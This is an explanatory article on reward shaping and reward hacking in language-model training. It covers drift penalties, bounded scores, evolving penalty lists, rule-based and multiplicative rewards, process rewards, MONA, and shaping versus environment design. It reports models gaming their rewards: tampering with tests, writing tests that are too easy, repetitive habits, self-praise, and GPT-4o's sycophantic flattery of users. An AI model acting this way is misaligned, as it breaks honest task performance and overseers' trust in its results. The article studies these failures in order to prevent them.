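where a and b are constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is 7.4.

The decline can continue until the model's answers are nonsense. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model on unadjusted scores, it answered a request for presentation slides about chip design with phrases about celestial gardens and cosmic threads.

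### A penalty for drift

The most common adjustment subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. If training has made an answer three times as likely, the penalty is β log 3, or about 1.10β. The log ratio averaged over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, so researchers call this term the KL penalty. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so researchers can also split the penalty by token.

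The policy that maximises the adjusted reward has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the average adjusted reward gives

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

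With this penalty, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every answer the starting model might have written, instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the neutral reply, but with β = 1 it does so only 23 per cent of the time, for an average value of 1.23. The neutral reply becomes more likely than the left-leaning one only if β is below about 0.46.

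The penalty thus preserves the starting model's faults as well as its fluency, so even a perfectly accurate reward may not be the best one to train on. Developers can compensate by exaggerating the differences between scores. If they train on 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, the neutral share rises to 69 per cent and the average value, still measured by the user's original values, rises to 1.69. Wang, Lin and colleagues proved that when scores must lie between 0 and a limit B, the best training reward gives B to every answer whose value is above the average that the resulting policy achieves, and 0 to every answer below it.

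Their experiments used a smoothed version of this rule to steer models as they generated text, without retraining them. GPT-4 rated the results at least as good as those of unadjusted steering in about 67 per cent of comparisons. This is modest evidence because ties counted as successes, so two identical methods would also score above 50 per cent.

The drift penalty may do little more than early stopping to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but didn't measurably improve the large model's score. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. In Fu's experiments, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the answers, as one would expect if the penalty keeps a model from moving too far past the point where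 its answers are best.

Miao and colleagues argue that penalties on token probabilities restrict training too much, for example by penalising a reworded answer even if its content stays the same. They instead measure distance inside the reward model, which they train to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers appeared as outliers in this internal representation, so the method penalises answers that lie far from the starting model's usual ones. This allows more freedom of wording, but it only protects against hacks that the reward model represents as unusual.

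### Bounding the score

Fu and colleagues studied reward hacking mainly under PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the two dominant training algorithms along with GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in an answer, and compares the actual return with that prediction.

"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" proposes two principles for adjusting the score. The reward should have an upper limit, because very large rewards are hard for the critic to predict and because reward hacking began in the paper's experiments once the raw score passed about 6. The reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off gradually, because in the experiments, low scores were safer to optimise than high ones.

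Their method, Preference as Reward, compares each answer with M reference answers from the starting model:

reward = (1/M) Σₘ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref,m))

By the Bradley-Terry formula, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to that reference. If the only reference answer scores 1, raising the new answer's raw score from 2 to 6 adds 0.262 to the reward, while raising it from 6 to 10 adds only 0.007.

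A higher raw score still earns a higher reward, so the incentive to hack is smaller but does not disappear. How much remains depends on the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an answer that scores 6 and one that scores 10. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the bounded reward chooses the second answer 52 per cent of the time, whereas with raw scores it would choose it almost always. Fu and colleagues used a much weaker penalty of 0.005, which raises the 52 per cent to 79 per cent. They accept that hacking will occur if training goes on long enough.

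They compared their method with seven alternatives on Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, and the win rates are corrected for length. The "best checkpoint" is the saved version with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Method | Change | Win rate after one pass through the data (%) | Win rate at best checkpoint (%) |
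|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Train on the raw score | 0.1 | 70.5 |
| WARM | Average the weights of several reward models | 60.7 | 70.0 |
| ODIN | Separate length from quality in the reward model | 0.0 | 69.0 |
| Reg | Discourage large scores when fitting the reward model | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Meanstd | Rescale by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Clip | Limit scores to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0 | 70.6 |
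| Minmax | Rescale by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| LSC | Take the logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Preference as Reward | Average the sigmoids | 70.8 | 69.4 |

Fu and colleagues claim that Preference as Reward's win rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods, but their detailed results show a lead of 3.8 points over Minmax, or 4.4 without the length correction. When training was extended to two passes through the data, Preference as Reward maintained its win rate better than Minmax or WARM did.

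The best checkpoints are all similar in quality, including the one with no adjustment, so bounding the score didn't produce a better model than stopping at the right time. It did give developers more time in which to stop, which is useful because they may not be able to tell reliably when quality has begun to fall. But a bound can remove useful distinctions between answers. When Wang, Lin and colleagues cut scores off at a maximum, good and excellent answers received the same reward, which made one steering method do worse than it did with unadjusted scores.

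GRPO undoes much of the compression when it rescales the rewards within each group. Multiplying every score by a positive constant or adding a constant has no effect at all. The sigmoid is nonlinear, so part of its effect survives. With a reference score of 1, four answers with raw scores of 6, 7, 8 and 10 produce these advantages:

| Raw score | Advantage from the raw score | Advantage after the sigmoid |
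|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1.18 | −1.63 |
| 7 | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.96 |

The highest-scoring answer receives a smaller push than before, but still a substantial one, even though its reward is only 0.007 above the lowest. In Fu and colleagues' tests, GRPO with the sigmoid did slightly better than unadjusted GRPO late in training. They saw no reward hacking with or without the sigmoid, and suggested that this was because GRPO has no critic.

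### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, a method from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leaves the reward model's score unbounded and subtracts points for particular bad habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for flaws in the answers that training is making more likely. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the flaw in answers to at least two different prompts. A smaller language model then checks every rollout against the current list:

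reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed flaws in y)

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled rollouts shows its flaw.

Baldo and colleagues tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing. For counselling, they used 10,000 private conversations and a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. For writing, they used 12,414 story prompts and a public reward model trained on readers' preferences. The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps. The baseline used the reward model alone.

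| Task and external test | Training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1 to 6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1 to 6) | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0 to 100) | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The baseline earned higher scores from the reward model in both tasks while its results on the external tests declined. Dynalize also reached a better peak than the baseline, so in these runs it did more than delay the decline. Training used a variant of GRPO, which has no critic, so removing the critic doesn't prevent reward hacking in general.

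The baseline's faults were mostly repetitive habits. By the end, about 60 per cent of its counselling replies to new conversations began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect that most of them start the same way. Letting the reward model score several turns of a conversation did not prevent hacking. The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

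The researchers also tried to repair the reward model itself by training a new one on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 that contrasted clean answers with flawed ones. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined, this time mostly because of different flaws. A fixed reward model may therefore always have some weakness that training can exploit, whereas researchers can add new habits to a penalty list after they appear.

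These results warrant caution. Each condition seems to have had a single training run, and language models scored the external tests. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the main results, although two other judges also preferred Dynalize on the counselling task. The penalties also reflect one language model's idea of good counselling. Several of the 20 written for that task concern unrequested explanations of why a technique works, so a single explanation could incur several deductions despite the method's check for duplicates. The experiments also did not compare Dynalize with bounded scores or a stronger drift penalty.

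### Rules combined with a learned score

Developers can also write the rules before training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to teach a model when and how to refuse. They wrote short statements that can be true or false of an answer, such as that it apologises, judges the user or contains forbidden content. A language model estimated the probability pᵢ that each statement was true, and the total reward was

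r(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(x, y)

The researchers fitted the weights wᵢ to examples ranked according to their written policy, so that the total score put the answers in the right order. The right weights depend on the reward model as well as the rules. If the reward model gives 3 to a harmful answer and 1 to a polite refusal, the rules have to add over 2 points more to the refusal than to the harmful answer. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

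As with hand-written terms, a gain in one added signal can make up for a loss in another. OpenAI blamed such a trade-off for a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the changes. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

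This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest answer 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. If the total reward is the primary signal plus w times the rating, the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.57. Below that weight, the ratings may do no harm and could help the model choose between equally honest answers.

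OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

Multiplication limits this sort of compensation. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, described by Yuan and colleagues in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The reward is

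helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Take a request that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A detailed answer that would enable serious harm might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an explanation that leaves out the dangerous details 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of 0, but a completely unhelpful refusal also earns nothing. OpenAI reported that the resulting models were more helpful, gave safer answers to such ambiguous requests, and made less severe mistakes when they did fail.

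Both methods depend on a language model to apply the rules correctly. If it gives a harmful answer the top safety score, the product rewards the most helpful version of that answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training exploits faults in judges that score answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria. They deliberately added a fault of known size:

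reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

The favoured feature was either particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The experiments used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking, which began as early as step 68 with blessings in health answers and as late as step 478 with self-praise in the instruction task.

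Hacking began earlier when a feature was correlated with good answers at the start of training, because rewarding good answers also made the feature more common. The training reward can therefore reinforce a habit well before it becomes an obvious hack.

Self-praise did the most damage. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with the normal judge, and 23.7 after training with the judge that favoured self-praise. But a general test with another language model as judge showed no such loss, possibly because that judge also favoured the same habits. An external evaluator is a useful check only if it doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses. The experiments used one small model and simple artificial faults, so they show how hacking can develop but not how common it is with ordinary judges.

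### When the reward arrives

Other methods change which part of an answer receives the reward. This can help a model learn from long reasoning, where one wrong step may invalidate the steps that follow. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete answer. In 2023, OpenAI researchers built a large dataset for process reward models by having people label individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems.

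Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a step's label can record whether the step is correct in itself or estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer from there. If developers add up the correctness scores, they reward extra steps. A sound solution with three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 totals 2.6, while a solution with a serious error that scores 0.1 and ten trivial steps that score 0.9 each totals 9.1. Yang and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues that uses the lowest remaining step score instead of the sum. The sound solution would then get 0.8 and the faulty one 0.1, however many trivial steps it contained.

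An estimated chance of success can serve as a potential. Suppose a model starts a problem with an estimated 40 per cent chance of success. Its first step raises the estimate to 70 per cent, its second raises it to 90 per cent, and it then gives the right answer for a task reward of 1. If the potential at the end is 0 and γ is 1, the rewards for the two steps and the answer are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They total 0.6, which is the task reward minus the initial potential of 0.4. If the answer were wrong, the rewards would always total −0.4. As with any such potential, the best policy stays the same, whereas adding up raw step scores can change it.

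Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models often beat outcome models at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear during reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. Step labels are also expensive, and developers must first decide what counts as a single step.

Redistribution divides a finished answer's score among its tokens without changing the total, so it needs no step labels. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Chan and colleagues set each token's share using the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token contributes to the model's internal calculation. If the whole answer scores 2 and a token's share is 0.3, that token receives 0.6. They relate this method to potential-based shaping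 and report faster and more stable training.

Keeping the total score unchanged is not enough for the usual guarantee for potentials, which also requires a potential to depend only on the text so far. Attention weights computed on a finished answer can also depend on later text. Suppose a model has written half an answer and can finish it in two ways, one with a total score of 1 and the other 1.5. If the first half receives 20 per cent of the score with the first ending and 80 per cent with the second, the rewards still to come are 0.8 and 0.3. An algorithm that credits each token only with later rewards would then favour the worse ending. Redistribution preserves the total score of a complete answer, including any error the reward model made, but developers still have to check how their algorithm assigns credit within the answer.

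Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, deliberately changes the optimum. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025 to prevent hacks that take several steps to set up. Instead of the full return, MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

ordinary credit = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA credit = rₜ + approvalₜ

The optimisation is myopic because later rewards don't affect the credit for a step, but the overseer can still look ahead when judging whether the step is a good idea. In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, because these led to a reward later. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depended only on the overseer's judgment of them, so making them easy brought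 no benefit. The other experiments used a loan-review task and a small grid world in which an agent could block a camera. MONA prevented the multi-step hack in all three settings.

MONA's drawback is that it rewards a good long-term plan only if the overseer recognises its early steps as useful. It also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as an answer that misleads the overseer. If the overseer bases its approval on the rewards that eventually followed, training again rewards the model for setting up a hack.

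## Why shaping is hard to tell from choosing the training environments

A developer who finds a coding model tampering with its tests can subtract points for tampering, or repair the tests so that tampering no longer raises the score. Most people would call the subtraction reward shaping and the repair a change to the environment, but in some training runs both produce the same update to the model. The two are hard to tell apart partly because researchers use "environment" in two senses, and partly because, mathematically, changing what happens after an action can often replace changing the reward for it.

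### Two meanings of "environment"

In classical theory, the environment is the world in which the agent acts. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines it by its states, actions and transitions. The reward, the starting states and the rule for ending an episode belong to a separate "task", and one environment can support any number of tasks. If a designer moves the charger's point from cell 4 of the corridor to cell 1, the corridor is the same environment. Shaping, in this sense, doesn't change the environment. Ng and colleagues' theorem also separates the reward from the transitions, since it allows any transitions but holds them fixed while the reward changes.

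A language-model environment usually includes its grader. A set of programming problems, for example, comes with tests, so a developer has to edit the environment to correct a faulty test. Environment curation, the work of choosing, repairing and removing tasks, tools and graders, therefore includes many edits that a theorist would describe as changes to the reward function, R.

Other researchers use the terms differently. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) uses "environment shaping" for changes to the reward, observations, actions, starting states and conditions for ending an episode early. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) calls teaching a simulated robot to run backwards "environment design", although the researchers changed only the reward function.

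### The same policy from a reward or a transition

The simplest overlap is in forbidding an action, which a designer can do by deleting it or by giving it a reward of minus infinity. If every state has at least one permitted action, no optimal policy chooses a forbidden one, so both versions have the same optimal policies. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) mentions the minus-infinity reward in a footnote, as a way to treat states with different numbers of actions as though they all had the same number.

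A finite penalty often has the same effect on the best policy as deleting a move from the environment. In the earlier A-B-G example, a bonus of 3 for reaching B made endless looping better than going straight to the goal, which returned 12. Deleting the move from B back to A leaves only the straight route. If the designer instead penalizes that move by c points, going back and then straight to the goal is worth 0.9 × 12 − c, or 10.8 − c, while moving on to G is worth 10. Any penalty above 0.8 therefore gives the same best policy as deleting the move.

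Transitions can also make an action less attractive without forbidding it. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left to a place worth 10 or right to a place worth 9, and the designer wants it to go right. Subtracting 2 from the reward for going left reduces the value of that option to 8. A trapdoor that drops the agent into a pit worth 0 on a fifth of its trips left has the same effect, since 0.8 × 10 = 8.

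In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) studied such steering as a security threat. An attacker who knows the environment alters it during training to force a learner into a chosen policy. The mathematics would be the same for a well-meaning teacher. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that, for learners that maximise their average reward per step, editing rewards can always make the chosen policy optimal, but editing transitions sometimes can't. For example, if every step earns the same reward, the agent has no reason to care where it goes, so changing where its actions lead can't steer it. When editing transitions does work, one method is to make unwanted actions more likely to lead to the state with the worst prospects.

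In a simulation with four states and two actions, an attacker tried to make the agent always move right by editing either the rewards or the transitions (the outcomes of actions). That policy also had to beat every alternative by a set margin in average reward. Editing rewards worked for every margin tested, up to 1, while editing transitions failed above 0.85. In a known environment, then, editing rewards can produce any fixed choice of actions that editing transitions can, but not the reverse. The attacker can also combine the two. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that jointly changes the rewards and outcomes of unwanted actions and leaves the target policy's own rewards and transitions unchanged.

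Shaping the reward and choosing the environment can produce the same policy with different consequences. Farsang and Szegletes (2021), in *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the best policy for a robot that collects empty cans. When its battery is low, it can search, wait or recharge. A search earns 1 point if the battery lasts, but the robot loses 2.5 points if the battery dies and someone has to rescue it. With a 60 per cent chance that the battery lasts, recharging is best, but searching becomes best if the penalty falls below about 0.67. Solving the same equations with the penalty kept at 2.5 shows that searching also becomes best if the battery's chance of lasting rises above about 85 per cent. Either change gets the robot to search, but people have to rescue it after 40 per cent of its low-battery searches with the smaller penalty and fewer than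 15 per cent with the better battery.

### Four rollouts in one group

The overlap is exact in a single GRPO group. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. Two fail honestly and score 0, one passes honestly and scores 1, and one tampers with the tests and also scores 1. The table shows the advantages under several possible corrections.

| Correction | Scores used | Each honest failure | Honest pass | Cheat |
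|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair the grader so that the cheat scores 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Add a shaping term of −1 to the cheat | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Add a shaping term of −2 to the cheat | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Screen out the cheat | 0, 0, 1 | −0.71 | 1.41 | No update |

Without a correction, training reinforces the cheat as strongly as the honest pass. Repairing the grader and subtracting 1 from the cheat's reward give the algorithm the same four rewards, so the updates are identical. This holds only if the monitor that triggers the penalty flags exactly the rollouts that the repaired grader would fail.

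A shaping term can also penalize cheating more than a repaired grader would. With a term of −2, training pushes the model away from cheating more strongly than from honest failure, which has an advantage of 0. A term of −10 brings the cheat's total to −9 and gives each honest failure an advantage of 0.49, so training makes honest failures more likely. A repaired grader that scores from 0 to 1 would never have this effect in a group containing an honest pass.

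Screening removes rollouts that cheat from the update, so they neither encourage nor directly discourage cheating. The model may still cheat less often, because making honest passes more likely leaves less probability for everything else.

The repair and the penalty can have different effects in tasks with several steps, because a repair may change what the model sees while it works. Suppose the model can run the tests before it submits its program. With the faulty tests, it tampers, sees that every test has passed, and stops. A penalty lowers its score only after the rollout ends. With repaired tests, the model sees that the program still fails and may go back and fix it. If it succeeds, the fourth rollout gets a reward of 1 and the advantages return to −1, −1, 1 and 1, but now neither of the reinforced attempts involves tampering. The repair has changed the transitions as well as the reward,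 because the test output is part of the text the model continues from. A repair to a hidden grader that runs only after submission doesn't have this effect.

### Where the equivalence ends

Two changes that lead to the same optimal policy can have very different effects on learning. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared penalising invalid moves with masking them, which sets their probability to practically zero. The agents played a simple strategy game in which a worker earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. At each step, the agent first had to pick a unit to command. A random choice had a 12.5 per cent chance of being valid on a 4-by-4 map, but only about a 0.35 per cent chance on a 24-by-24 map.

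With masking, agents averaged 40 points on every map. With a penalty of 0.01 for each invalid action, they also averaged 40 on the smallest map, but none of the penalties tested raised the average above 1 point on the three larger maps. On the largest map, agents with the 0.01 penalty learned to avoid choosing invalid units but averaged only 0.5 points.

Masking has the opposite weakness, in that the agent doesn't learn to avoid the masked actions. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest, where agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. A single update shows why. Suppose four actions are equally likely, and the agent chooses the first and earns a reward of 1. Ordinary training changes the actions' underlying scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If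 the third action is masked, the changes are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the masked action's score stays the same. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training therefore discourages a valid action with a poor result more than an invalid one.

The distinction matters when developers prevent a cheat instead of penalising it. If they make the test files read-only, the model may try to edit them, see an error and learn that editing fails. But that doesn't teach it to leave the files alone on a user's computer where editing works. A penalty can teach the model not to tamper even when it could, if the model tampers during training and the monitor catches it.

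Shaping is also limited by what the agent can observe, because no reward can supply information the agent needs when it chooses an action. If the charger is in the middle of the corridor and the robot can't tell which side of the charger it is on, it needs a better sensor. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* measured how much the designers' choices matter by removing them one at a time from benchmark robot tasks. On one task, the original environment gave a score of 7,554. Making the reward sparse lowered the score to 5,237, while removing the designers' choices of actions lowered it to 67 and removing their choices of observations lowered it to 0. The ranking may differ on other tasks, but reward shaping clearly wasn't the main thing that made this one learnable.

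The equivalence can also fail when the transitions change after training. The can-collecting robot's designers could get it to search on a low battery in simulation either by reducing the rescue penalty to 0.5 or by giving it a battery that lasts 90 per cent of the time. If they then build the real robot with the original battery and let it calculate a new best policy from the reward it was given, it will still search on a low battery if the penalty was reduced, but recharge if the penalty was left unchanged. A robot that kept its trained policy would search in both cases.

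*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes a method for inferring an expert's reward from its behaviour in several environments. The expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Repeating the same maze would reveal only one goal, because the expert would never visit the others. The method therefore chose each new maze as the one where acting on its current beliefs would lose the most reward compared with knowing the true reward function. After three mazes, it had located all the goals and most of the lava. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another, which is a reason to test a model outside its training environments.

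### Environment design as a research subject

Researchers have long applied the word "shaping" to changes outside the reward. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, extended it to changes in a task's physical laws. Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017), in *Shaping in Practice*, used "training wheels", temporary physical modifications, to help a real robot leg mounted on a boom learn to hop fast. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page, *shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, changing the leg's effective weight altered how reward varied across possible ways of hopping, but not the reward formula.

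*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explicitly borrows the term "shaping" from reward shaping and uses it to mean changing the available actions to make learning easier. In a computer game, for example, the original actions might be every key press and mouse movement, and a designer could remove the keys the game doesn't need.

In *Learning to Design Games*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017) went further and trained the environment's transitions. In their example, an agent looked for the shortest path through a maze while a second learner redesigned the maze to make that path longer. They showed that any such problem can be recast with the environment as the agent. In the recast problem, the state is the original agent's position and move, the action is the position that follows, and the original agent's policy supplies the transitions. Both versions produce the same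 sequences of events with the same probabilities and rewards, so a standard method for improving policies can also improve environments, as long as the transition probabilities can vary continuously. They can't in mazes with solid walls, which needed a different method.

These design choices also affect how reliable published results are. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found that starting states, control frequency, limits on joint force and other details strongly affected whether simulated characters learned to move. They argued that such choices help make many results in the field brittle. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) still called the subject underexplored. It found agreement that environment design affects training, but found only one earlier algorithm for automating the choice of observations.

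### Tasks, curricula, prompts and impossible problems

Choosing training tasks leaves the reward for each rollout unchanged, but it can have the same effect as changing it. Under GRPO, giving every rollout on a task the same score makes all the advantages 0, which is equivalent to leaving the task out, apart from the wasted computing time and any separate drift penalty. Including a task twice doubles the number of rollouts the model learns from, but doubling the task's reward has no such effect, because GRPO cancels the increase when it divides by the standard deviation. With an algorithm that uses raw rewards, either change would double the task's expected influence.

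A curriculum usually changes the order of the tasks or where the agent starts. In the 100-cell corridor, starting a randomly moving robot one cell from the charger cuts the average time to reach it from 9,900 steps to 198, and half the time the robot gets there on its first step. The designer can then gradually move the starting point back. Moving the start need not change the best policy, because the best action in each cell doesn't depend on where the robot began. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar argument for shaping the environment, for example by putting many rewards near the start, and tests the agent in the original environment.

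Other curricula change the reward, as ThinkPrune does when it tightens its token limit. Konidaris and Barto combined a curriculum with shaping. Their agent learned to predict reward by practising on a series of easy tasks, and they then used its predictions as shaping rewards on harder tasks.

Adding an instruction such as "do not edit the tests" changes the prompt, which is part of the state. If the grader only runs the tests, the reward for any given program stays the same. The instruction may still affect training by making the model less likely to try tampering, which leaves fewer successful cheats to reinforce. But if the grader is a language model that checks whether the answer followed the prompt, the instruction also changes the reward. The model may also behave differently for users who leave the instruction out.

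Training a model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure changes both the tasks and the reward, and neither change works well alone. If developers add impossible tasks but keep a grader that only checks whether the tests pass, tampering is the only way to score. When three rollouts fail honestly and one tampers, the one that tampers receives an advantage of 1.73. If developers instead give partial credit for admitting failure on every task, the model has a reason to give up on problems it could solve.

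Even with a sensible grader, the share of impossible tasks acts much like a reward weight. Suppose a fraction u of the tasks are impossible, admitting failure on one earns b points, and an honest attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability q. If the model can't tell the two kinds of task apart and never cheats, always giving up earns more on average when

ub > (1 − u)q

Suppose a model has a q = 0.5 chance of solving a solvable task, which earns 1, and receives b = 1 for admitting failure on an impossible task. If 20 per cent of tasks are impossible, an attempt earns 0.4 on average and giving up earns 0.2. Giving up would earn more if developers raised b above 2, or if they kept b at 1 and made more than a third of the tasks impossible. The first change looks like shaping and the second like choosing data. If the model can recognise impossible tasks, neither change creates the same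 incentive to give up on solvable ones, provided that admitting failure on those earns nothing.

### Possible boundaries

One way to draw the line is whether the original task reward survives as a separate number, which is the basis of Bahrpeyma's narrow definition. This works well for a progress bonus in chess, where wins and losses remain the standard. It works less well for the coding model. A penalty for cheating leaves the old test score in place, but the developers no longer trust that score. Repairing the grader overwrites the old score, but the developers could keep a copy of the old grader and calculate both scores, so whether the original reward survives can depend on whether they kept that copy.

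A more useful test is whether the change affects the score or the experience. If developers could apply the change by rescoring stored rollouts from one version of the model, it is a change of reward. If they would have to run the model again because different tasks, tools or messages would lead to different rollouts, it is a change of experience. This test applies to a fixed model, since any change of reward will alter later rollouts once the model has learned from it.

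| Change | Does the original score remain? | Where the change acts |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged cheating | Yes | Score |
| Repair to a hidden grader | Only if developers keep the old grader | Score |
| Repair to tests the model can run | Only if developers keep the old tests | Score and experience |
| Blocked action | Yes | Experience |
| Different selection or order of tasks | Yes | Experience |
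| Added instruction | Yes, unless the grader reads the prompt | Experience, sometimes score |
| Impossible tasks with credit for admitting failure | Only for the old tasks | Score and experience |
| Screening | Yes | Neither; it acts on the update |

This test groups a repair to a hidden grader with shaping terms, which matches the mathematics, though engineers would call the repair an environment fix. The test doesn't show whether the change is good or whether the developers regard it as part of the task.

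Shaping also can't be identified by whether developers can remove a change after training, like Heim's training wheels, because both rewards and environments can be temporary or permanent. A language model normally answers users with no grader running, so nearly every part of the training reward is removed in this sense. The important question is whether the behaviour persists. Huang and Ontañón's masked agents kept only part of their skill after the mask was removed. A model that continues to learn after developers remove a penalty for cheating may start cheating again, because nothing in the remaining reward discourages it.

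### Whether the distinction is worth keeping

The strongest reason to distinguish shaping from choosing the training environments is that their guarantees differ. Ng and colleagues' theorem on reward shaping doesn't cover new tasks or tools, and changes to transitions need their own proofs. *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction* (2020) gives separate guarantees for changing only the reward and changing only the transitions, even though it derives both changes from the same simplified model of the task.

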